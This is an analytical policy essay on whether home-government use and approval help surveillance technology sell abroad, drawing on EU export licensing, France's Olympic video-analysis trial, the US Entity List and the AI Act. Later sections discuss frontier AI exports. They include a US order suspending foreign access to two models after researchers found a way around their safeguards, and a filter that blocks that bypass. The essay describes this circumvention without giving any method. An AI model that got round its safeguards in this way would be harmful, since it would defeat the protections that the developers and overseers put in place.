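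MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) summarises the stated goals as possible changes to deal with new security threats while reducing the burden on business, two aims that are in tension. Human Rights Watch wants a heavier burden on surveillance firms. It proposes that governments publish the exporter, the end user, the value and the reasons for each decision, and that companies publish their risk assessments.

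Those disclosures would also help to test the launchpad claim. Matching a list of licensed exporters with police contracts in the same countries would show which firms had a home customer before they applied for a licence. The list would still omit every product that needs no licence, so how the definition is worded matters as much to researchers as to campaigners.

### Restraint or endorsement

A licence requirement restrains sales if it leads officials to refuse some or companies to abandon some. Officials issued 13 refusals in 2024, and the halted aircraft show that a government can reverse its decision partway through an order. Nobody has measured how many deals companies abandon.

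Licences may also help firms to sell. A company can tell a nervous bank, an investor or a foreign parliament that its government has examined the deal and found nothing wrong. Poland did much the same in its reply to Human Rights Watch, answering a question about Rwanda's conduct by saying that the proper agencies had approved the sale. The licence data contain nothing about how buyers see licences, so this is an inference from what licences make possible.

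A licence is very weak evidence of a product's quality. Suppose the doubtful foreign buyer from the earlier example thinks 30 of 100 products are good, and officials refuse a licence to four. Even if all four were bad, 30 of the remaining 96 would be good, so a licence would raise the buyer's estimate only from 30% to about 31%. In reality officials examine the buyer's likely behaviour and the risk of misuse, so a licence may be no evidence at all of how well the software recognises faces.

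Buyers have more reason to care about whether the supplier can deliver and maintain the system. A licence reassures them about delivery, but only until the political climate changes. The Austrian manufacturer's customer received part of its order and then lost the rest, and Pakistan had a similar experience with Sandvine. A buyer who remembers such cases may prefer a supplier from a country with looser controls, in which case strict licensing would shift sales to other exporters without reducing total sales by much.

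A licence can also embarrass the government that grants it, as the Greek approval of Predator exports did. The strongest practical reason for disclosure is that officials who expect publicity may refuse more licences. Under the present reporting rules, officials can expect very little publicity.

Comparing member states could show whether the rules restrain exporters. Companies in ten countries need a licence as soon as they have grounds to suspect their product will be used for repression, while competitors elsewhere in the EU need one only once they know it will. If the stricter rule works, exports of unlisted surveillance software to repressive governments should have grown more slowly from Italy or Denmark than from Spain or Germany after the laws took effect. A researcher would have to find those sales in contracts and company announcements, since most never pass through a licensing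 office.

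## What happened to exports when the law changed

Testing how home approval affects exports requires a date when the rules changed and a record of foreign sales before and after it. Governments and companies have changed their rules several times since 2019, but no full sales record is available for any of these changes, so this section relies on contracts and company statements.

| Change | Date | Effect on use at home | What the launchpad claim predicts for sales abroad |
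|---|---|---|---|
| Three US firms stop or limit police sales of facial recognition | June 2020 | Less use of those firms' products | A fall for those firms |
| France's Olympic trial of video analysis | May 2023 to March 2025, revived later | Legal for a time | A rise, mainly for firms in the trial |
| EU ban on most live facial recognition by police | February 2025 | Illegal in most cases | A fall, after some delay |
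| US Entity List additions | October 2019 | None | No change |
| Israel's shorter list of destinations | November 2021 | None | No change |
| US proposal on facial recognition exports | July 2024 | None | No change |

The last three changes left home use alone. If sales moved after one of them, something other than home use moved them.

### France's Olympic trial

A French law of 19 May 2023 let software analyse live images from CCTV cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The software looks for eight things, including abandoned packages, overcrowding, weapons and people in prohibited zones. The law rules out facial recognition and other biometric identification, according to CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* Like the parking software in Nice, these tools are borderline cases of surveillance AI because they watch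 people without identifying them.

The government's commercial ambitions predated the law. Picaud's *Major Events* describes a 2020 contract between the state and the security industry. The interior minister and a junior economy minister signed it with the head of an industry body, who was also deputy chief executive of the defence company Thales. They wanted to make France "a world leader in smart city security", and the first project on their list was security for major events and the Paris Games. A year earlier, an official in the prime minister's security secretariat had told a meeting that France needed to find a way to legislate within 18 months so that it could test tools like facial recognition in real conditions.

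These officials evidently believed something close to the launchpad claim, which makes the French law a worse test of it. If ministers changed the law partly because French companies were ready to compete with American, Chinese and Israeli ones, those companies might have sold more abroad anyway. The same selection problem arises when police forces choose their suppliers.

Home use also began before the law. The official evaluation, Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), names Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes among the cities that had bought such systems before May 2023. Software makers had taken advantage of the legal uncertainty to sell to companies and public bodies.

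Wintics, a Paris firm, supplied most of the software in the trial. According to a trade fair listing from the French export agency, Business France (2023), more than 50 local authorities and infrastructure operators "in France and abroad" already used the company's Cityvision product. Police began testing under the new law only in March 2024, so Wintics had foreign users before it had an Olympic installation. The listing doesn't separate foreign users from French ones, and some may have used Cityvision only to count traffic.

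The trial brought in little money. An award notice on TED, the EU's database of public tenders, ranks Wintics first and another French firm, Videtics, second for a framework agreement worth at most €2 million before tax, with no guaranteed minimum. Even if that cap applied to each of several regional lots, the total would be small compared with the $114 million that Albania agreed to pay Presight. According to Picaud, the state had already set aside €25 million to test new security technology at other events, such as the Roland Garros tennis tournament. If the law helped French firms abroad, it probably did so by letting them test their products in public and associating them with the Olympics.

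In the tests, the evaluation committee judged the software broadly satisfactory at spotting intrusions, traffic and dense crowds, uneven with abandoned objects and firearms, and very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen. Few alerts led officers to intervene. The Paris police made limited use of the software during the Games because they had so many officers on the ground and preferred to rely on them.

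A foreign police force that reads the committee's report learns not only that Paris used the software, but also that there is good reason to consider it for guarding a closed area and good reason not to buy it for detecting fires. A home trial with a published evaluation is therefore much more likely to lose a firm some sales than an ordinary police contract with unpublished results.

The contract rules let researchers compare approved suppliers that had installations in France with approved suppliers that had none. The government selected four suppliers, Wintics, Videtics, Orange Business and ChapsVision. A lower-ranked supplier got work only if the firm above it declined, which never happened. Wintics supplied the Paris police and the two big transport operators, SNCF and RATP, and Videtics supplied Cannes, the only municipality that took part. The other two firms had the government's approval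 but no installation to show. If exports depend on installations rather than approval alone, Wintics and Videtics should have done better abroad with this kind of software than Orange Business and ChapsVision. There are no public figures for any of the four firms' foreign sales of it, and with one or two firms on each side, differences in size could hide the effect.

The best company evidence is a deal between Wintics and Milestone Systems, a Danish maker of video management software. Digital Terminal's *Milestone Systems Joins Royal State Visit to France* reports that the two firms signed an agreement during a Danish royal visit to Paris to develop AI models for uses such as public safety. The announcement cites their work together at the Olympics as their track record. The Olympics therefore served as a reference, but for joint development rather than a sale to a foreign police force. Milestone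 also knew Wintics's software firsthand, which is better information than a reference gives.

French video firms without an Olympic installation are also expanding abroad. Vizzia, which was not one of the four suppliers, is opening offices in Britain and Italy, Leprince-Ringuet reported in the technology publication Sifted. Foreign growth by French firms after 2023 is therefore not necessarily an effect of the law.

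The trial then lapsed, which should have been informative. The government had tried to extend it to the end of 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill. On 24 April 2025, more than three weeks after the trial expired, the Constitutional Council held that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. A separate law for the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until 2027.

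Wintics and Milestone signed their agreement during the Danish royal visit of 31 March to 2 April 2025, just as the legal basis for the trial ran out. The expiry evidently didn't make the Paris Games less useful as a reference. A firm can keep citing them whatever happens to French law afterwards, so if the launchpad claim is right, exports should decline only slowly when a permission ends.

Parliament adopted a wider public order law, known as RIPOST, on 21 July 2026, according to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026). It extends the trial to 2030 and expands it beyond events. La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, writes in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that police will be able to use the software around buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time, with no limit on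 renewals. The group considers this almost permanent.

Routine use would be a better reference for exporters than the Olympics, because foreign cities want to know how the software performs on an ordinary day with ordinary staffing. The evaluation committee also found the software more useful at routine events than during the Olympics. But the ministry has yet to say which places qualify, and nobody knows whether Wintics and Videtics will keep the work. Any effect on foreign sales is unlikely to show before 2027.

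### American firms that stopped selling to police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three American companies restricted their facial recognition business within a few days of each other. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until Congress passed a law regulating it.

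The law did not change here, but the companies' decisions cut home sales on a known date. If the launchpad claim is right, the three firms should then have struggled to sell facial recognition to police abroad. But in 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that one of them, IBM, had won a £54.7 million contract for a British Home Office platform that would match fingerprints and photographs for the police and immigration services. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the platform was not for mass surveillance.

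One contract is weak evidence against the claim. IBM had already built a biometric database for the British government, so the Home Office could judge the company on its own experience and did not need to rely on that of an American police force. Even before the pauses, none of the three firms was a leading supplier of facial recognition to police. Amazon and Microsoft do not publish their foreign police sales, and the largest count of international deals stops in 2021, which is too soon to show a decline. The pauses also coincided with the pandemic, which disrupted police budgets and travel.

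### The EU ban and its reach abroad

The AI Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Its restriction on live facial recognition in public places applies to police use, so companies may still make such systems. Some other prohibitions bar companies from putting certain systems on the EU market. These include systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV.

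None of this stops a company in the EU from selling the same system elsewhere. The European Parliament tried to change that with an amendment adopted on 14 June 2023 and published in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The amendment would have extended the act to providers supplying prohibited systems outside the Union if the provider or distributor was inside it, but it was dropped in negotiations with national governments.

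If the launchpad claim is right, European makers of live facial recognition will sell less abroad. The rival prediction is that they will export more, because they have lost customers at home and nothing stops them from selling elsewhere. There are no sales figures that would settle the question. Herta is the obvious firm to watch, but it won its Indian railway contract three years before the ban, so that contract doesn't show how the ban affected exports.

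A decline would also take time to appear. Under the EU's three-year rule for references, a system that a European police force installed in January 2025 would count until January 2028, so an early study that found no effect would be weak evidence that the law had none.

Sweden has used the act's exceptions to authorise live facial recognition for its police, while Spain has not. Comparing Swedish exporters with Spanish ones is complicated because any EU firm can bid for a Swedish police contract. If the Spanish firm Herta won one, it would have a reference from an EU police force without any change in Spanish law. For a supplier in the single market, the home country's law may matter less than that of the most permissive member state.

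The same problem is more obvious in Britain. If the Home Office's consultation leads to a new statute, researchers will have a clear date to use. But the Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition software from NEC, a Japanese firm, and a law that encouraged more British forces to buy from NEC would mostly add to that company's customer references. Comparing British exports before and after the law would miss this effect.

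### Israel's list of destinations

Israel tightened its export policy in November 2021 but did not restrict what its own police and intelligence agencies could use. The business newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those it dropped.

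NSO Group shrank after the law changed, though its sales should have held up if home use mattered most. In August 2022 its chief executive stepped down, and the company cut about 100 of its roughly 700 jobs. It also said it would concentrate on customers in NATO countries, the kind still on the list.

The ministry's decision doesn't fully explain NSO's troubles. On 3 November 2021, about three weeks before the news of the shorter list, the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which made it hard for the company to buy American technology and frightened its lenders. Apple sued it the same month. NSO is a private company, and neither it nor the ministry publishes sales by country, so the public record doesn't show how much each event contributed.

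It is also unclear whether the governments Israel dropped from its list went without spyware. Greece licensed exports of the rival spyware Predator ten days before Calcalist's report. The shorter Israeli list can't have been the reason for that sale, but buyers could evidently already get licensed spyware from inside the EU. Israel's decision probably reduced Israeli firms' sales more than it reduced spyware sales overall.

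### The US Entity List

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List for their part in repressing Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region and eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with American technology needs a US licence, which officials may refuse. The listed companies can still sell their own products to any willing buyer.

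The listing is the clearest example of home use working against exports. Washington punished the companies for serving Xinjiang's police, the kind of customer that counts as an asset under the launchpad claim. After that, any foreign ministry running a routine check on Hikvision would find the accusation.

Even so, Hikvision's overseas security revenue grew every year from 2023 to 2025. The listing may still have done harm, because overseas sales might have grown faster without it. The US government had stopped buying Hikvision's cameras two months before the listing, and from late 2022 American regulators refused to approve its new equipment for sale, so the worldwide total probably hides a fall in the United States behind a rise in Asia or Latin America. Firms that depend on advanced American chips probably suffered more than camera makers did.

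The listing is evidence against one version of the launchpad claim, in which buyers abroad treat Chinese police use simply as a mark of quality. Faced with the same accusation over Xinjiang, some buyers shunned the companies and others kept buying, depending on whether they, or somebody with power over them, objected to how the police had used the products.

### A proposed US control on facial recognition

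The United States came close to licensing facial recognition exports directly in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed two new controls on the technology. The proposal would also have restricted exports to certain foreign security agencies and the support Americans could give them (BIS, 2024). According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024), the facial recognition controls covered systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning.

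That wording could have caught live face-matching systems that fall outside the EU's definition of a cyber-surveillance item. But BIS called the controls "unilateral", meaning other countries had not agreed to adopt them, so a buyer whom Washington refused could have gone to a Chinese or European firm.

No final rule based on the proposal seems to be in force as of December 2026. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists among the department's withdrawn rules a proposal to change which items need a licence for crime control reasons. That description fits the facial recognition controls, but the firm does not name them, so it could refer to another rule.

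In September 2025 BIS scrapped a 2024 rule under which officials would normally refuse licences for firearms exports to 36 countries. *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported that BIS acted after manufacturers complained that the rule would cost them "hundreds of millions of dollars per year in lost sales". The manufacturers had an incentive to give a high figure. Still, American police and civilians kept buying guns throughout, and the industry evidently did not think this huge home market would protect its exports from a refusal.

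The facial recognition controls never took effect, so they can't be used to test the launchpad claim. Some companies may have postponed foreign deals while they waited for a decision, but there is no public record of such delays.

### Whether a ban at home should cover exports

European lawmakers faced this question in 2023 and left exports out. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* quotes its adviser on AI, Mher Hakobyan, calling the reluctance to act a "flagrant double-standard". The reasoning is that if the EU prohibits a system because it poses an unacceptable risk to human rights, the risk is no more acceptable when the people under surveillance live elsewhere. They may be in more danger, since they are less likely to have a court or a data protection authority to turn to.

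An EU export ban on prohibited AI systems would have legal precedents. The EU already forbids the export of equipment whose only practical use is torture or execution. France banned the production of pesticides containing substances that the EU had prohibited, even for sale abroad, and in 2020 its Constitutional Council accepted that lawmakers could consider harm to the environment in other countries.

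Campaigners later found that companies were still exporting the banned pesticide substances themselves, because the law covered only finished products. A ban on exporting "live facial recognition systems" might leave a similar gap. A firm could sell the face-matching engine alone, since it has many lawful uses, and let a local contractor connect it to the cameras.

Opponents of an export ban can fairly say that the AI Act regulates what police do in Europe and that the EU should not decide the matter for other countries. Sweden's parliament chose to allow live facial recognition under conditions, and another country's parliament might do the same. A ban would treat a democracy with careful rules the same as a dictatorship. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, officials can also refuse one buyer without banning a product for everyone.

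The problem with this last argument is that the dual-use regulation mostly does not cover facial recognition, so lawmakers who relied on it in 2023 left a gap between the two laws. But not all of Amnesty's examples fall into that gap. It cites Dutch-made cameras that Israeli police use in occupied East Jerusalem. Ordinary cameras are legal in the Netherlands, so a ban on exporting whatever is illegal at home would not have covered them.

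Industry also argues that if one company stops selling, another will take its place, and Pakistan's switch from Sandvine to Geedge partly supports this. Face matching is widely available from Chinese, Japanese and American companies, so an EU ban would probably affect who supplies most foreign police forces more than what technology they have. The argument is weaker for spyware that can break into a modern phone, because few companies can make it. It also doesn't address the objection that a European company should not do the work even if somebody else will.

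The EU could avoid several of these difficulties with a narrower rule that bars exports of any product when the buyer's stated purpose would be illegal for police in every member state. Public tenders for surveillance systems usually describe the purpose, so an exporter could hardly claim not to know it. Officials would still have to decide whether a foreign law contained safeguards comparable to Sweden's, and a buyer could describe its plans more vaguely in later tenders.

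## Whether frontier AI spreads in the same way

A foreign police force usually gets a face-matching system through a tender, a contract and months of installation, but it can start using a frontier AI model in an afternoon. An officer can subscribe and type questions into a website. A software company can connect its product to the model through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

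| Route to the user | Who runs the model | What the developer can see | Can the developer's government cut off users abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The developer | Users' requests | Yes, almost at once |
| Programming interface | The developer or a cloud company | Requests, but often not the person behind them | Yes, through the developer or cloud company |
| Download | The user | Nothing | No, though it may be able to block later versions |

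### Data and money from a home government

Police data may have improved Chinese facial recognition because few private firms can collect so many pictures of the same people. Developers of general-purpose models train them mostly on text, code and images that they can gather without help from the police, so such data probably matters much less to these models. Police files could matter more to a specialised product, such as a tool that sorts witness statements.

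The police would also have to let the developer learn from their files. When the American company Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it required large business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Masnick writes in *export controls*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, that this scared off some of them, although Anthropic insisted it wanted the data only for safety reviews. Police forces have at least as much reason to be careful with their files.

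The US government has also changed a frontier model by testing it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's safeguards, and the company worked closely with the government on a new filter. The filter blocks one known way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which probably made the model less useful to some programmers. Foreign customers got the same filter as American ones, so the home government's inspection changed the exported product too.

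Government money matters most to a firm that can't raise enough elsewhere. Northrop spent $1.2 billion on a fighter that nobody bought, but a leading AI developer has many customers and willing investors. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when the company had been in open dispute with the US Defense Department for about two months. Bove adds that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts. But a developer can replace even a large customer with many small ones. For example, a hypothetical government contract worth $100 million a year brings in as much revenue as about 417,000 people paying $20 a month.

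A first police contract could matter more to a small firm that builds a police tool on someone else's model. Such a firm has its own development costs and few possible buyers, like the Chinese software firms that were more likely to export after working for the police. This is an inference from facial recognition to language models, and the Chinese result depends on a handful of exporters.

### Proof of quality when buyers can try the product

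A ministry can learn a good deal about the quality of language models by giving the same hundred documents to three of them and comparing the answers. Surveillance cameras are harder to judge, because a visitor to a police command centre learns little about how often they pick out the wrong person. Use by the seller's own government should therefore matter less to buyers of language models than to buyers of surveillance systems.

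The spread of Chinese models in the United States fits this expectation. The Record reported in November 2026 on a study by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who found that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. The chairs attributed this to the models' low cost, easy customisation and good performance. The companies had no official encouragement, and the chairs call the trend a security risk.

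The chairs also want the government to build up American open models, which gives them a reason to stress how attractive the Chinese ones are. Anthropic's June test of other models provides some separate evidence on quality. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the software flaws that Fable 5 had found in a disputed demonstration. Anthropic wanted to show that the task was easy, so the result doesn't show that the two models are equally good at harder work.

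Companies like these have engineers who can test a model, run it and fix problems. A provincial police force may want a supplier to install the system and take responsibility for it, so it would care about the supplier's past installations. The American evidence is therefore strong for private companies but only suggestive for foreign police.

The Chinese government has not left exports entirely to the market either. Chinese state media said in October that Beijing had cleared the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). This permission to export is not evidence that Chinese agencies use the models.

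The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If the government did so, companies with federal contracts would have to stop using the models for that work, while similar companies without contracts could keep them. Comparing the two groups could show how much official disapproval matters relative to price and quality. This would test the effect of approval in the buying country, which the launchpad claim leaves out.

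Researchers who count deals will also miss foreign police forces that download a free model, because those forces sign no contract and publish no tender. The launchpad claim is about sales, and a model with downloadable weights could spread to many police forces without being sold.

### The American export programme

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under it, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package with five layers: chips and other hardware, data tools, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. American officials present the approved packages to governments and companies abroad as what the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* calls a "menu". Companies offering an approved package may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal finance. The department may reject a proposal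 if, for example, people associated with a member company are under criminal investigation over export controls, according to its *FAQs*.

The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme for the department, received 78 applications by the June 2026 deadline. The department had chosen a first batch of 33 packages by 17 November, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. A day earlier, Stan had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would be among more than two dozen "national champions". In the programme's rules, almost the same term refers instead to a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the models for a package in its own country.

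Security uses are eligible. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives "law, defense, government administration" as examples of what an application can be for, alongside education, farming and transport. Foreign public bodies can be buyers. The examples do not name policing or surveillance, but nothing in the list of required contents rules them out. A package could therefore contain a tool for searching police files, though that doesn't show that any of the 33 does.

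Officials can approve a package before they know who will buy it. Applicants must identify end uses and buyers that could raise export control problems, but the department accepts preliminary information because applicants may not have a buyer yet. A later sale may still need a licence. When assessing a package, officials consider compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. They do not consider human rights separately, whereas EU officials do when deciding on a surveillance export.

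In this programme, past exports help a firm to export more, and home use has no formal role. The rules do not require any American public body to have used the package. The lead company must, however, affirm that it has experience of supplying customers internationally. A firm with many American police customers but no foreign ones would fail that condition. Private customers abroad could be enough to meet it.

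The official endorsement is also weak evidence of quality, because the department doesn't score or rank packages and approves every eligible one it judges to be in the national interest. A foreign ministry that knows this should read approval mainly as a sign of Washington's political support, which may be what it wants to know if it fears losing access later.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Such deals raise the selection problem again. Nvidia and Microsoft already sell all over the world, so a foreign sale by either after November 2026 would be poor evidence that the programme works. The department partly anticipated this, saying that a proposal would generally have a stronger case where American engagement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology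 from a "country of concern" such as China. Swaying that buyer would change who supplies it but might leave the number of AI systems in the world about the same.

Researchers could test the programme fairly well if the department published the applications. The unsuccessful applicants also wanted to export, so they would make a better comparison than companies that never applied. Each application had to name its target markets, so researchers could compare a package's sales there with its sales elsewhere, unless the target was the whole world. Applications for specific deals, which opened on 30 November, will be harder to use because the buyer is already interested before the company applies.

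The packages resemble safe city systems more than subscriptions. They include hardware that somebody has to ship and install, often with local partners, and the companies can ask for loans, guarantees and political risk insurance. It is reasonable to infer that American finance could sway a government choosing a national AI system, as Chinese finance did in Ecuador, regardless of what American agencies use at home.

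The programme is also meant to spread American rules. CyberScoop reported that the executive order seeks worldwide adoption of American AI "standards, and governance models". Officials favour packages that follow American cybersecurity standards, though they accept comparable ones that suit the buyer's country. A ministry that built its systems to the American standards would find it easier to buy from American firms again. This shows what Washington intends, but not that any country has copied an American rule and then bought more American AI.

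### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government can also cut off foreign users' access to a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for foreign nationals, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from identifying software flaws.

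The order was the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The facial recognition controls that Washington proposed in 2024 seem never to have taken effect, but this order applied the day Anthropic received it.

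Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everybody, and a restriction on foreigners temporarily became a ban at home as well. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere. With cameras, a government can allow home use and forbid exports because each system goes to a known place.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, while Anthropic was still working with it to extend Mythos 5 to other American and foreign partners. The next day Fable 5 became available worldwide, and Anthropic announced that access to both models was back. In its announcements, Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models, faster reports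 of ways around its safeguards and teams of its staff for joint research.

American organisations therefore regained Mythos 5 up to five days before foreign ones. This order matches the launchpad claim, which predicts that foreign access follows home approval. But the first approval need not have caused the second, because the same government had blocked access for both groups and restored it after a single set of negotiations.

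Foreign users lost the newest models for about two and a half weeks. This made little difference to their ability to exploit the flaws in the Amazon report, if Anthropic is right that every model it tested could match Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Washington could not withdraw Kimi K2.7 from anyone who had already downloaded it. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, because by Anthropic's account it finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Foreign organisations that used it to defend their networks could not simply switch to an equivalent.

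The episode may have had a longer effect on trust. A camera network can keep working when its supplier leaves, but a model that runs on its developer's computers stops when the developer turns it off. A government ministry abroad that remembers June 2026 has a reason to prefer a model it can download and keep, and many of the best such models are Chinese. Comparing how much Anthropic's American and foreign business customers spent before June and after July would help to test this inference about buyers' motives, since both groups lost access but foreign customers have more reason to fear a repeat.

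Some foreign users may not know that they depend on an American model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for tools that call the restricted models indirectly, including software that automatically adopts a developer's latest version. A police force abroad could lose part of its case management system because of an order restricting a model it didn't know the system used.

### A developer that refused its own government

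In the usual form of the launchpad claim, the government decides what its police and armed forces may do and the supplier sells them the tools. In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the supplier tried to limit what the government could do. Bove writes that the department called the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Masnick, who sides firmly with the company, writes that Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that limited a few uses.

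Government approval was therefore not enough for home use, because the developer had a veto. Camera makers could write similar terms into a contract, but would find them hard to enforce after delivery. A developer that runs its own model can see many of the requests and stop serving a customer. The veto is much weaker once the customer has the weights, whatever the licence forbids.

The department could look for another developer with looser terms. If several developers offer similar models, one company's refusal affects who supplies the government more than what the government can do. The refusal would matter more if all the leading developers set the same limits, or if the refusing company's model were much more capable than the others.

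Anthropic's refusal concerned its own government, so it is not evidence of how the company would treat a foreign police force. Such promises can be narrower than they sound. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020 but later won its British contract to match photographs for the police. How a foreign government used Anthropic's models would depend on the contract and how closely the company checked compliance.

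The label could have made foreign ministries hesitate to buy from Anthropic, since its own country's defence department had called it a risk. But by November the Commerce Department, which had restricted Anthropic's newest models and then lifted the restrictions, was planning to promote the company abroad. All of this happened within a year.

Buyers could draw opposite conclusions from the label, as they did from Chinese camera makers' work in Xinjiang. A ministry that wanted a model for surveillance might see Anthropic as an unreliable supplier, while a data protection authority might see it as a company that had turned down a powerful customer on principle.

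### Language models in police systems

The dispute is evidence that a defence department wanted the freedom to use language models for surveillance enough to fight over the contract. Whether police already use them in monitoring systems is harder to establish from contracts. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes an agreement between ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and Hootsuite, a Canadian company best known for software that businesses use to manage their social media accounts. The agreement covers AI monitoring of social media, image recognition and analysis of historical data.

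Those terms do not establish that the software uses a language model, because software can also flag posts by keyword or sort them with a small classifier trained for that task. Counting every such contract as a use of a language model would overstate how far the models have spread.

The contract shows another route into surveillance. Hootsuite built its business on commercial customers, so its reputation probably came from them and not from police at home. If products like Hootsuite's start to include language models, a foreign agency could get one through an upgrade to software it already uses for ordinary publicity, without buying a dedicated surveillance system.

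Language models would be useful to police wherever there is more text than officers can read. EU exporters already sell software that searches intercepted messages and maps a suspect's contacts, and a language model could also summarise or translate those messages. It might help most where trained staff are scarce, as they were in Ecuador, because police would need fewer of them if a model drafted the summaries. This is inference from what the models can do, and police might find that the models make too many mistakes for the work.

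Exports of this kind would be even harder to trace than cameras sold through a distributor, because the contract for a police tool built on a language model names the company that sells the tool and may not name the model's developer. An American developer could have users in a foreign police force without knowing it, and a Chinese developer whose model weights can be downloaded would have no way to find out.

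Public buyers could track the spread of language models by requiring each bidder to name the model behind its product and the company that runs it. They would have to ask again after every major update, because a supplier can change the model without changing what officers see on their screens.
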